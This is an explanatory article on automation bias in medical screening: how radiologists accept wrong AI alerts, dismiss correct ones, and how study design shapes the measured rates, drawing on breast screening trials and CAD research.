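# Automation bias and expert overrides of alerts from second readers and AI

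## Alerts, overrides and the errors an expert can make

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. The term comes up when experts work alongside a second opinion, such as a computer program that reads the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as a radiologist, or software that warns a doctor about the dose on a prescription. An alert, or flag, is a signal from a colleague or a machine that a case needs action the expert has not taken or may not take. The expert can act on the alert or override it, which means dismissing it. Experts can err by accepting alerts they should have overridden or by overriding alerts they should have accepted. Both errors are easiest to study in breast screening, because many programmes have two readers for every case, record what each decided, and learn in later years which women had cancer.

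### One mammogram, from first reading to final decision

A hypothetical woman of 58 attends the NHS Breast Screening Programme, which invites women between 50 and 70 for a mammogram every three years. The steps in her screening are real, and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) followed them using past screens from two London centres, with an AI system from Google in place of the second reader.

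The first reader looks at four images, two of each breast, and calls them normal. The AI system analyses the same images, marks suspicious areas with boxes and gives each box a score. The highest score becomes the woman's score, and the system raises an alert if it is above a preset threshold, called the operating point. In this case, the system raises an alert, with one box in the left breast. A lower operating point would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms. The developer set the operating point separately for each centre, using 10,000 cases from that centre.

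The first reader has judged the images normal and the AI system has marked an area as suspicious, so the case goes to arbitration, in which one or more experts settle a case that a reader has flagged or on which readers disagree. Two accredited readers work together. They first look at the current images and those from the woman's previous visit, and only afterwards see the first reader's written opinion and the AI system's box, both at the same time. The box has no score, and the software does not analyse previous images, so the pair have evidence that the system lacked. They grade each breast on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 mean no further action and 3 to 5 mean recall, which is calling the woman back for further tests. The area in the box looks much as it did three years earlier. They override the alert with a grade of 2, and the woman's next appointment is the routine one.

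Nobody can know that day whether they were right. That depends on the reference standard, the later evidence used to judge whether an alert was correct. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if pathology confirmed one within 39 months of the mammogram. That window includes interval cancers, which are found between two screening visits, and next-round cancers, which are found at the following visit. To count as free of cancer, a woman generally needed a normal result at the original screen and another at least 24 months later. If this woman finds a lump after twenty months and a biopsy shows cancer, the alert will be counted as correct and the pair's decision as an error.

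Overriding a correct alert is an error by the reference standard, but not necessarily bad judgement. A tumour that causes a lump at twenty months may have been faint or absent on the original images. The system may also have flagged the right woman but drawn its box in the wrong place. Arbitrators who see healthy tissue inside that box have a good reason to dismiss the alert, even though the record will show that they overrode a correct one. For that reason, Warren and colleagues checked the system's boxes against rectangles that other experts had drawn around the cancers, and kept accuracy about the woman separate from accuracy about the location.

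### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that a reader flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the reader does not flag. Both describe the reader, human or AI, at a given operating point. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the condition.

An AI system's sensitivity and specificity can be much higher than its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are correct. In a made-up example, 8 of 1,000 women have cancer, and the system flags 100 women, including 6 of those 8. Its sensitivity is 75%, and because it doesn't flag 898 of the 992 healthy women, its specificity is about 90.5%. Yet its PPV is only 6%, since 94 of the 100 alerts are wrong. Arbitrators have to dismiss most of these alerts to be right, so a high number of overrides is not by itself evidence that they are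 making mistakes.

A PPV also needs to be labelled with its stage of screening, because each stage has its own. For example, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reported separate PPVs for recall (the share of recalled women who had cancer) and biopsy. The PPV of alerts is a third quantity, and usually the lowest, because arbitration has not yet removed any false alarms.

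### The possible outcomes

An alert can be correct or wrong, and the expert can act on it or not, which gives four outcomes. Cases without an alert add four more, and these matter because an expert can rely on the absence of an alert as easily as on an alert.

| The case and the system's output | Expert acts | Expert does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Condition present, alert (correct alert) | Correct alert accepted; expert finds the condition | **Correct alert dismissed; condition missed** |
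| Condition absent, alert (wrong alert) | **Wrong alert accepted; needless tests** | Wrong alert dismissed; no needless tests |
| Condition present, no alert | Expert finds the condition without help | **Expert and system both miss the condition** |
| Condition absent, no alert | **Expert raises a false alarm without help** | Expert and system both leave the case alone |

The bold cells are errors. In two of them, the expert makes the same mistake as the system, either by accepting a wrong alert or by missing something the system also missed. In the other two, the system is right and the expert decides against it. The rates that researchers use to measure overrides differ mainly in which cells they use as the numerator and denominator.

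### Where the term comes from

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" in 1996, according to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Mosier and Skitka defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is an effort-saving shortcut, in this case taking the machine's answer instead of looking at the instruments.

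Aviation was a natural place to study automation bias because cockpit computers had begun to calculate fuel-efficient routes, navigate and diagnose faults, work that pilots used to do in their heads. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of such aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make two kinds of mistake. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research programme, defines them. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In a screening clinic, a reader makes an omission error by passing over a visible tumour because no box surrounds it, and a commission error by recalling a woman because of a box when her earlier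 images show the same harmless feature.

Both definitions concern the cause of an error, which the table of outcomes doesn't show. When the reader and the system both miss a tumour, the reader might have missed it anyway. To isolate the effect of an aid, Skitka's group had eighty students carry out a simulated flying task, half of them with a monitoring aid that prompted them about events on their gauges and map. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events, and the researchers compared how often each group missed those six, so they could attribute any excess in the aided group to the aid. The group could only count commission errors, not compare them, because, as Skitka pointed out, a person with no aid has no wrong directive to follow. Radiologists rarely have an always-accurate source to check an aid against, but the students did. The group had told them that the gauges were always accurate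 and that the aid was not, so they had no good reason to follow the aid when it contradicted the gauges.

Later work linked automation bias to complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated task less closely when other tasks compete for attention. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed them together and proposed a single model based on attention.

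### The opposite error

The arbitrators in the opening case gave too little weight to a correct alert. This is under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias, and is neither an omission error nor a commission error. Discussions of automation bias often include under-reliance, and using one name for both causes trouble because a remedy for one can worsen the other. Telling readers to be more sceptical of the machine should reduce commission errors, but it may well lead them to dismiss more correct alerts.

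In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning over-reliance, from disuse, meaning neglect or under-use. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Dzindolet and colleagues defined misuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid is wrong, and disuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid is right. These definitions are clear, but they don't distinguish errors made after an alert from errors made when there was none. Misuse includes both accepting a false alarm and missing a tumour that the system also missed. It is better to separate these cases when studying overrides.

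*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, places automation bias at one end of a range of reliance and "algorithmic aversion", or mistrust, at the other, with the best performance somewhere between. This range is useful, but mistrust is not the only reason readers dismiss correct alerts. A reader who trusts the system may still dismiss one after looking hard and seeing nothing, or because he or she has already called the case normal and discounts evidence to the contrary. The latter is confirmation of prior judgement, which can occur whatever the reader thinks of machines.

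Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a different range, from calibrated to uncalibrated reliance. In calibrated reliance, clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the system's output as one item of evidence and verify any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors their judgement and they settle disagreements by deferring to it. Sánchez presents this as a conceptual framework, without data, and it does not cover the case at issue here, in which a clinician forms a view first and then settles every disagreement in his or her own favour.

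### Four workflows

Clinics arrange readings differently, so experts who meet an alert differ in whether they make the decision, what they know by then, and whether they have already committed to an answer. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) sorts the AI arrangements into independent readers, triage and concurrent overlays. Triage mostly determines how many people will read a case. Some versions dismiss low-risk cases with no human reading, which leaves no expert to override the AI, so the four workflows below are limited to those in which a person still decides.

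**AI as independent second reader, then arbitration.** This is the arrangement in the opening case. The AI system's output counts as a separate reading, and arbitrators judge its alerts. They know that the human reader called the case normal and the AI flagged it as suspicious, because the AI's boxes lie over the images and the human opinion is on paper. They may have formed an impression from the images, but they have not recorded a decision that they would have to reverse. Local rules determine which cases they see. One of the London centres arbitrated only disagreements, so an alert that matched the first reader's recall led straight to further tests. The other arbitrated every case that either reader marked for recall, so its arbitrators could override even an alert that the first reader agreed with. German screening uses a consensus conference that includes both initial readers, instead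 of arbitration by a fresh pair. If an AI system replaced one of those readers, the other would help to judge alerts that contradicted his or her own reading.

**An alert after the expert has read the case as normal.** Eisemann and colleagues studied a "safety net" in the German programme. The software selects the most suspicious examinations in advance but does not show the radiologist which ones they are. If the radiologist reads one of them as unsuspicious, an alert appears with a suggested location, and the radiologist must review the decision and accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists therefore judge alerts that contradict their own readings, seconds or minutes after making them. Accepting the suggestion changes the reading to suspicious, which is enough to send the case to the consensus conference but does not by itself recall the woman. The AI also has some influence on the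 first reading, because the same software tags the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. A radiologist who opens an untagged examination knows that the software did not class it as normal.

Other designs also give the alert late but have a different person judge it. In one described in the radiology review, the AI system acts only after two human readers have agreed not to recall, and its alert goes to an arbitrator.

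In a concurrent overlay, the radiologist sees the system's marks during the ordinary reading and so knows what the system suggests before deciding anything. The system's output does not count as a separate reading. Dzindolet and colleagues thought automation bias could operate only when the aid's answer arrives before the person's own. The overlay also leaves the sparsest record of the expert's decisions, because without an earlier verdict to compare with the final one, a dismissed mark looks the same as one the reader never considered. In two of the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the software had no operating point. It displayed heat maps and continuous scores, and each radiologist decided how high a score had to be before it mattered.

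**A second reader who reviews the first reader's marks.** Here the alert comes from a colleague. The second reader sees the first reader's opinion, perhaps with the area of concern drawn on a diagram, before forming their own. NHS arbitrators also see what both readers wrote and drew. The table of outcomes still applies, since the second reader can accept a wrong mark, dismiss a correct one, or pass over a tumour because the first reader left it unmarked. In the German programme the two initial readers work independently, so their agreement that a mammogram is suspicious reflects two separate judgements. When the second reader has seen the first one's marks, agreement is weaker evidence because some of it may be deference.

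## How often correct alerts are dismissed in breast screening

How often experts dismiss correct alerts depends on whether the original screening also found the cancer. In the London study that supplied the opening case, arbitrators overruled the AI system's alerts for about one in five of the flagged women who had cancer. They overruled about one in 25 of these alerts when the original screening had also found the cancer, and three in four when the cancer was found only later.

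### How the London study worked

Warren and colleagues drew 25,000 women from each of two centres, starting with screens from 2016. The centres' records held fewer interval cancers than a national database reported, so the team added cases from 2011 to 2018 to make up the difference. They also replaced most women whose normal result had no later screen to confirm it. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the AI system could not process, for example because of breast implants, and 44 with inadequate records. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 (1.6%) had cancer within 39 months. The original screening had found 352 of these cancers (screen-detected cancers). Another 136 were interval cancers and 235 were next-round cancers.

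Each case went through two workflows. The human arm used the two readers' original decisions, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI system's. Under the centres' own rules, 3,449 cases in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm needed arbitration. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, using the AI system more than doubled the number of arbitrated cases, from 891 to 2,158.

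Twenty-two accredited readers, 18 radiologists and 4 consultant radiographers, settled all 8,732 arbitrations, working in pairs that changed. They had 13.5 years of experience on average and read about 6,000 examinations a year, but only one had used AI before. Their training was a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI system's output next to the true answer. Their decisions affected no patients, because the real decisions had been made years earlier.

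### What the arbitrators overruled

The AI system flagged 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators overruled it for 2,307 of them (74%). They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer. Of these 2,400 overrides, 93 (3.9%) were errors by the reference standard. This percentage is the override error rate, which is the number of correct alerts dismissed divided by the number of all alerts dismissed.

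An alert still indicated a higher risk of cancer after two experts had reviewed and rejected it. Of the women whose alerts the arbitrators dismissed, 3.9% had cancer, more than twice the rate of 1.6% among all women in the study. The rate was about 0.7% among women whom the AI system did not flag. This estimate is based on the share of women with and without cancer who had at least one box on their images, as reported by Warren and colleagues. Those shares imply that the system flagged about 437 of the 723 women with cancer, which leaves 286 among some 42,000 women without an alert.

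However, the arbitrators were good at telling correct alerts from false ones. About 12% of all the AI system's alerts were correct, compared with about 30% of those that ended in recall and 4% of those the arbitrators overruled.

The correct-alert dismissal rate is the share of all correct alerts that the arbitrators dismissed, which is the 93 errors divided by the number of correct alerts. The override error rate does not measure this share. In the following table, the numbers of alerts are estimates from the published percentages, and the other counts are exact.

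| When the cancer was found | Women with cancer | Correct AI alerts | Alerts overruled | Correct-alert dismissal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Between screens (interval) | 136 | about 37 | 28 | 76% |
| At the next screen | 235 | about 68 | 52 | 76% |
| All | 723 | about 437 | 93 | 21% |

The overall rate of 21% slightly understates how often arbitrators dismissed the correct alerts they reviewed, because one centre arbitrated only disagreements, so some of the 437 alerts never reached an arbitrator.

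The original arbitrators had recalled the women with the 13 screen-detected cancers that the study's pairs missed, but pairs in the human arm missed such cancers too. They worked from the same two human readers' opinions as the original arbitrators, yet failed to recall about 26 of the 352 women with screen-detected cancers. Some cancers are likely to be missed in this way whenever a different pair of experts settles the same borderline cases, with or without an AI system.

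### The loss of early detection

One hope for AI in screening is that it will find cancers years before people do, and the AI arm's results before arbitration seemed to support this. Either the first reader or the AI system had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers and 34.0% of the next-round cancers, compared with 15.4% and 12.8% for the two human readers.

Arbitration removed most of that advantage. In the AI arm, sensitivity fell from 32.4% (44 women) to 8.8% (12 women) for interval cancers, and from 34.0% (80 women) to 8.1% (19 women) for next-round cancers. The human arm's sensitivity after arbitration was 5.9% for interval cancers and 5.5% for next-round cancers. Across all cancer types, the AI arm led by 70 women before arbitration and by 9 after it.

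Dismissed AI alerts account for most of this loss. The arbitrators in the AI arm decided not to recall 117 women who had cancer. The AI system had flagged 93 of them, and only the first human reader had wanted to recall the other 24.

The arbitrators also dismissed flags for many women with cancer in the human arm. They upheld the flags for 8 of the 21 interval cancers and 13 of the 30 next-round cancers that at least one reader had flagged. In the AI arm, they dismissed a larger share of both types. That alone does not prove that they judged the AI's flags more harshly, because they reviewed different cases in the two arms.

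After arbitration, overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm. The difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2) could easily be due to chance. Both figures are low because the long follow-up added cancers that the original readers could not realistically have seen. The AI arm was "noninferior", meaning that the data ruled out a sensitivity below the human arm's by more than the preset margin of five percentage points. Specificity was also close, at 96.8% in the AI arm and 96.5% in the human arm. Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with AI saved reading time but did not lead to earlier detection.

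If the arbitrators had accepted every AI alert, they would have recalled another 2,400 women, including all 93 with cancer. That is about 26 more recalls for each additional woman with cancer, and the share of women recalled would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. Whether the arbitrators could have picked out more of the 93 from among the 2,400 depends on what was visible on the mammograms.

### What "correct" means for these alerts

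These figures count an alert as correct even if its box missed the cancer. Warren and colleagues compared the AI system's boxes with the known location of the tumour in 84 of the 93 women and found the following:

- In 24 women, the system had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but had also drawn boxes elsewhere.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
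- In 36, it had not marked the cancer at all.

In 43% of these women, the system correctly indicated cancer but marked the wrong place. If an alert counts as correct only when it marks at least one cancer, the number of mistaken overrides falls from 93 to between 48 and 57, depending on the nine women whose tumour location is unknown. The override error rate falls from 3.9% to between 2.0% and 2.4%.

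A larger companion study suggests that the system often marks the wrong location for interval cancers, not only in the cases that arbitrators reject. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same system on 115,973 women from five screening services. It flagged 25.0% of the women with interval cancers. Of those alerts, 88.0% were in the correct breast but only 58.1% were on the precise lesion, so the system located about 15% of all interval cancers. When the system marks the right breast but the wrong place, recalling the woman might still reveal the tumour, or clinicians might clear the marked area and send her home.

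Even a correctly placed AI box may contain nothing that an expert could have recognised. For interval and next-round cancers, the reference annotators looked at the later diagnostic images, where they were available, and drew a rectangle on the earlier mammogram where the cancer would have been. The AI system's box could therefore overlap the rectangle even if no tumour was visible there, and further tests on the day might have found nothing. The study was retrospective, so nobody recalled these women because of the alert, and nobody can say how many of the 93 would have been diagnosed earlier.

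The MASAI trial followed women forward to measure whether AI support reduces interval cancers, randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could range from a reduction of about a third to a modest increase. MASAI did not test how arbitrators handle alerts from an AI second reader, but its result is a reason not to assume that every extra alert on a future cancer is a chance to prevent an interval cancer.

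Xi and Golden (2026), two members of the Google team, write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* that the panels "mistakenly overruled" the system's correct decisions on 93 cancers, and they call for work on experts' trust and on explaining the AI's results. Their description fits the 24 women in whom the system marked only the cancer, provided the cancer was visible, but not the 36 in whom it marked other tissue, because more trust would then have meant accepting a false finding.

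### What the arbitrators objected to

The arbitrators rated their satisfaction with the AI system's assessment of each case. They were somewhat or very dissatisfied in 87% of the 93 cases where they mistakenly overrode it, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. They therefore did not see the typical mistaken override as a close call. The ratings explain little about why they overrode the system, since people who have just rejected an assessment will naturally report being unhappy with it.

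Earlier mammograms better explain the dismissals. Of the 93 women, 75.3% had images from a previous visit, compared with 50.5% of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. An area that looks unchanged is reassuring, as in the opening case. But when earlier images existed, the pairs did not report much more often that the images had changed their decision (65.7% among the 93 women, compared with 60.0% in arbitrated cases generally). Comparing images over time probably helped the arbitrators dismiss false alarms and occasionally led them, by the same reasoning, to dismiss a cancer.

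Another possible cause is surplus marks, which are boxes drawn where there is no cancer. Women with cancer whose alerts the arbitrators overruled had an average of 1.27 surplus marks each. Warren and colleagues put this at nearly three times the number in women with cancer whom the arbitrators agreed to recall, and suggested that the surplus marks had distracted readers or made the system's alerts less convincing. That is plausible, but the comparison is partly circular, because in 36 of the overruled women the system had missed the tumour and every box was therefore a surplus mark. The average combines these women with those who had surplus marks alongside a correct one.

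The average of 0.12 surplus boxes in women without cancer is also a misleading comparison for 1.27, because about 93% of those women had no boxes. Those whom the system did flag had about 1.7 each, so an arbitrator would have seen about as many boxes on these cancers as on an ordinary false alarm.

In a survey after the study, 15 of the 21 readers who responded said they "somewhat trusted" the system, the second-lowest of five options. Only one reader chose the lowest. Asked when the system was unreliable, 12 said it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, which are often harmless), and 12 mentioned cases with previous images. These specific complaints about known weaknesses suggest that the readers did not simply dislike machines. However, Warren's team did not vary the number of boxes or hide the earlier images from some pairs, so these comparisons cannot show what caused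 the overrides.

### Alerts after a normal reading in Germany

The London arbitrators were judging other readers' opinions of old cases. Radiologists using the German safety net were in a harder position, because it appeared during live screening and contradicted a reading they had just made. The German study, PRAIM, by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI software for 260,739 of the women.

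The safety net used a much stricter threshold than the London system, flagging 1.5% of examinations (3,959 in the AI group) compared with almost 8%. Radiologists had read 2,233 of the 3,959 as normal and so saw the alert. They accepted it in 1,077 cases (48%) and did not in the other 1,156.

The consensus conference recalled 541 of the 1,077 women, and 204 of those recalled had cancer. Of these cancers, 142 were invasive, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts) and one was of another type. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all the women recalled in the AI group. Radiologists who had just called a mammogram normal were evidently willing to change their reading, often correctly.

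Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly too strong, since two readers examined every mammogram and the other reader could have marked some of the same women as suspicious. Still, 204 cancers are 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the extra 1.0 per 1,000 that the researchers estimated by comparing women screened with and without AI support.

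PRAIM cannot show how often radiologists dismissed correct alerts, because nobody knows how many of the 1,156 women had cancer. If one reader rejected an alert, the other could still send the woman to the conference. If neither sent her, she had no further tests, and any cancer would have been found only later. It is also unknown how many cancers there were among the 536 women whose alerts a radiologist accepted but whom the conference did not recall.

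The dismissal rate depends heavily on the missing number. If 1% of the 1,156 women had cancer, then, leaving aside the 536, the radiologists would have dismissed about 12 correct alerts and accepted 204, a dismissal rate of about 5%. If 10% had cancer, which fits the published results equally well, they would have dismissed about 116, and the rate would be 36%.

Eisemann and colleagues wrote that rejecting the alerts might have either rightly spared women needless tests or missed chances to find cancer early, and they planned to investigate after two to three years of follow-up. The last women in the study attended screening in February 2023, so three years have now passed for all of them. No follow-up of the rejected alerts appears to have been published by October 2026.

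There is some evidence that the radiologists took the alerts seriously. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those for which the software made no confident prediction and 16 seconds on those it tagged as normal. But the 99-second median includes both accepted and rejected alerts, so some rejections may have been much quicker. The radiologists could also choose between the AI software and their usual viewer for each examination. Some used the AI software mainly for mammograms tagged as normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The 48% acceptance rate therefore comes from radiologists who chose to keep using the AI software for at least some of the more difficult cases.

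### Ignored prompts from older software

Radiologists were dismissing correct alerts long before the current AI systems. Computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, was approved in the United States in 1998. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology* reports that more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography had CAD by 2016, although several studies had found that it did not improve diagnostic accuracy. One possible explanation for the lack of improvement was that the software marked cancers but radiologists ignored the marks.

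Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues (2012), in *Clinically missed cancer*, tested this at the University of Chicago. They assembled 300 film mammograms that radiologists had passed as normal in ordinary practice. The radiologists had missed a cancer in 66 of them, and the other 234 came from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years. Eight radiologists read the set with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), marking each suspicious lesion and recording how confident they were that the woman needed recall.

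On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct prompts for cancers that they had overlooked on their own. Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report that quotes the paper, gives the underlying numbers. With CAD, each radiologist found an average of 3.75 additional malignant lesions and ignored another 9.25 that the software had correctly marked. The percentage is therefore based on 13 lesions per radiologist and excludes prompts for cancers that he or she had already seen.

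There is also stronger evidence that the Chicago cancers were visible than there is for many of those in London, because at least one of two radiologists who looked back at the images could see each lesion. That makes it harder to excuse the ignored prompts by saying there was nothing to see, although a lesion is easier to see for someone who knows that the woman later had cancer.

CAD raised average sensitivity from 55% to 61%, but it also raised the number of women recalled from 76 to 86 out of 300. Both rose by roughly a tenth, so the additional cancers came with additional false alarms. The test was artificial because more than a fifth of the women had cancer, and all of those cancers had already been missed by a radiologist. It measures how readers respond to prompts on difficult cancers, so its 71% figure should not be applied to correct alerts in general.

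In one British trial, the rate at which correct marks were ignored depends heavily on which cancers are counted. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored* describes an analysis of 201 cancers from CADET II, a trial in which a single reader used CAD. The reader recalled 160 of the women and ignored correct marks on 16 others. Those 16 are 8% of all the cancers but 39% of the 41 that the reader failed to recall. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and her colleagues found no obvious pattern in the size and subtlety of the lesions, the number of CAD marks or other features of the mammograms that would explain why the marks were ignored.

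Another study, covered in AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity*, looked back at mammograms taken the year before cancer was diagnosed. CAD had marked nearly half of the cancers, and radiologists had ignored the marks. Destounis, who discussed the results, suggested that the reader is sometimes busy with another finding, such as a cyst in the other breast, and stops looking once that is dealt with. This error of attention, which radiologists call satisfaction of search, can happen without distrust of the software or attachment to an earlier judgement.

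According to Health Imaging, the less experienced radiologists in Chicago relied on CAD more, gained more from it and ignored fewer of its correct prompts. Nishikawa and colleagues thought that radiologists would be slow to gain confidence in the software in practice, because it so rarely marks a cancer they have missed. If radiologists recognise only a third of those marks as cancers, they may have to read several thousand mammograms before they find the software useful.

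## Accepting wrong alerts and trusting silence

Experts also accept some of an AI system's wrong alerts, and when the system fails to flag a cancer, they become more likely to miss it too. Experience clearly helps them reject wrong alerts, but there is much less reason to think that it helps them find cancers the system has missed.

### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI system

A 2023 experiment shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were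 wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the group sizes, and AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the years of experience. The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time. Dratsch said this had surprised him.

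The inexperienced radiologists' accuracy of 20% does not mean that they accepted 80% of wrong alerts. A radiologist could choose a wrong category other than the suggested one, and some wrong categories make no difference to the woman's care. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment cannot show how accurate they would have been without one. Correct suggestions probably raised their accuracy on the other cases, which would account for part of the gap.

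The simulated system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez points out is far more often than systems in clinical use. It is hard to say how this affected the result. Frequent errors give people more chances to notice that a system is unreliable, but these radiologists had just seen it get ten cases right in a row.

A later experiment found that radiologists followed wrong suggestions much less often. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane's group in Milan altered 30% of an AI system's suggested categories for 200 mammograms, moving each up or down by one category. When the six participating breast radiologists saw an altered suggestion before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). The rate evidently depends on how researchers set up the test, and neither experiment shows what rate to expect in a clinic.

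### False marks and wrong risk estimates

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested radiologists using mistakes made by a real product. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on brain scans from 20 patients. In ten of these scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. Each radiologist read every scan both with and without the software, in two sessions at least four weeks apart. In each session they had the software's help for half the scans, so practice should have affected both conditions about equally.

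When the inexperienced radiologists read the falsely marked places without the software, they were certain in 19 of 30 readings that there was no aneurysm. With the software's marks, they were certain in only 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced radiologists, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 among the very experienced. The inexperienced group also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these harmless findings, up from 9.

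Inexperienced radiologists also benefited from their willingness to believe the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but in a study of this size that drop could be due to chance. The very experienced radiologists had much less to gain, because they found 94% of the aneurysms without help. Kim and colleagues may have encouraged all the radiologists to defer to the software by first showing them five cases in which it was right and telling them to look at its marks before the original images.

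In an experiment published in October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) 15 written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases and estimates, and two radiologists checked them and decided the correct answers. Each case had one version with a suitable estimate and another with a deliberately wrong one, 33 to 80 percentage points away. Each resident saw only one version of each case, so they could not remember it from an earlier reading.

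Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was suitable and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth and fifth years did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. In malignant cases, the junior residents recommended the right step in 23 of 25 readings when the estimate was suitable and 12 of 25 when it was too low.

Many of the residents followed the machine's estimates despite doubting them. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 2 for the wrong estimates and 4 for the suitable ones. Even when they classified the findings correctly despite a wrong estimate, they chose the next step that fitted the estimate 19.4% of the time. The cases were text descriptions that already listed the findings, so the experiment tested what residents do about a known finding, not whether they would have spotted it.

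### Cancers that the system did not mark

Many radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed the software's developers had made it highly sensitive, and showed little concern about what it might miss. Kim and colleagues did not test whether that trust led to missed aneurysms. A University of Nottingham team tested the equivalent question for mammograms in a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026.

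In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they judged the same 60 with commercial software from Lunit, which marked any area with a suspicion score of 10 or more out of 100. The software's mistakes were real, but the researchers chose the cases to include many of them. The software had missed the cancer in 14 women and raised false alarms about another 14. It was right about the other 32, of whom 26 had cancer.

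On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader found about ten of these cancers without the software and five or six with it. On the 14 false alarms, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the typical reader cleared about three of these healthy women without the software and five or six with it.

Before they saw any alert, these readers wanted to recall about 79% of the women whom the software wrongly flagged. After seeing the alerts, they still wanted to recall about 61%. Without the earlier figure, the 61% would look like severe automation bias. A high acceptance rate for wrong alerts is therefore weak evidence of automation bias unless researchers also know what the experts would have done without the alert.

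Researchers at City University, London, had found a similar effect of missing prompts more than twenty years earlier, with CAD. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms with CAD output. Half the sets contained cancer, and for half of those cancers the output was incorrect. Another 19 readers then judged the same sets without CAD. Sensitivity was lower in the group that had CAD, and the gap was widest for cancers that CAD had failed to prompt correctly. *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) describes some of these cases, in which the software placed its prompts away from the cancer and could draw a reader's attention from the tumour.

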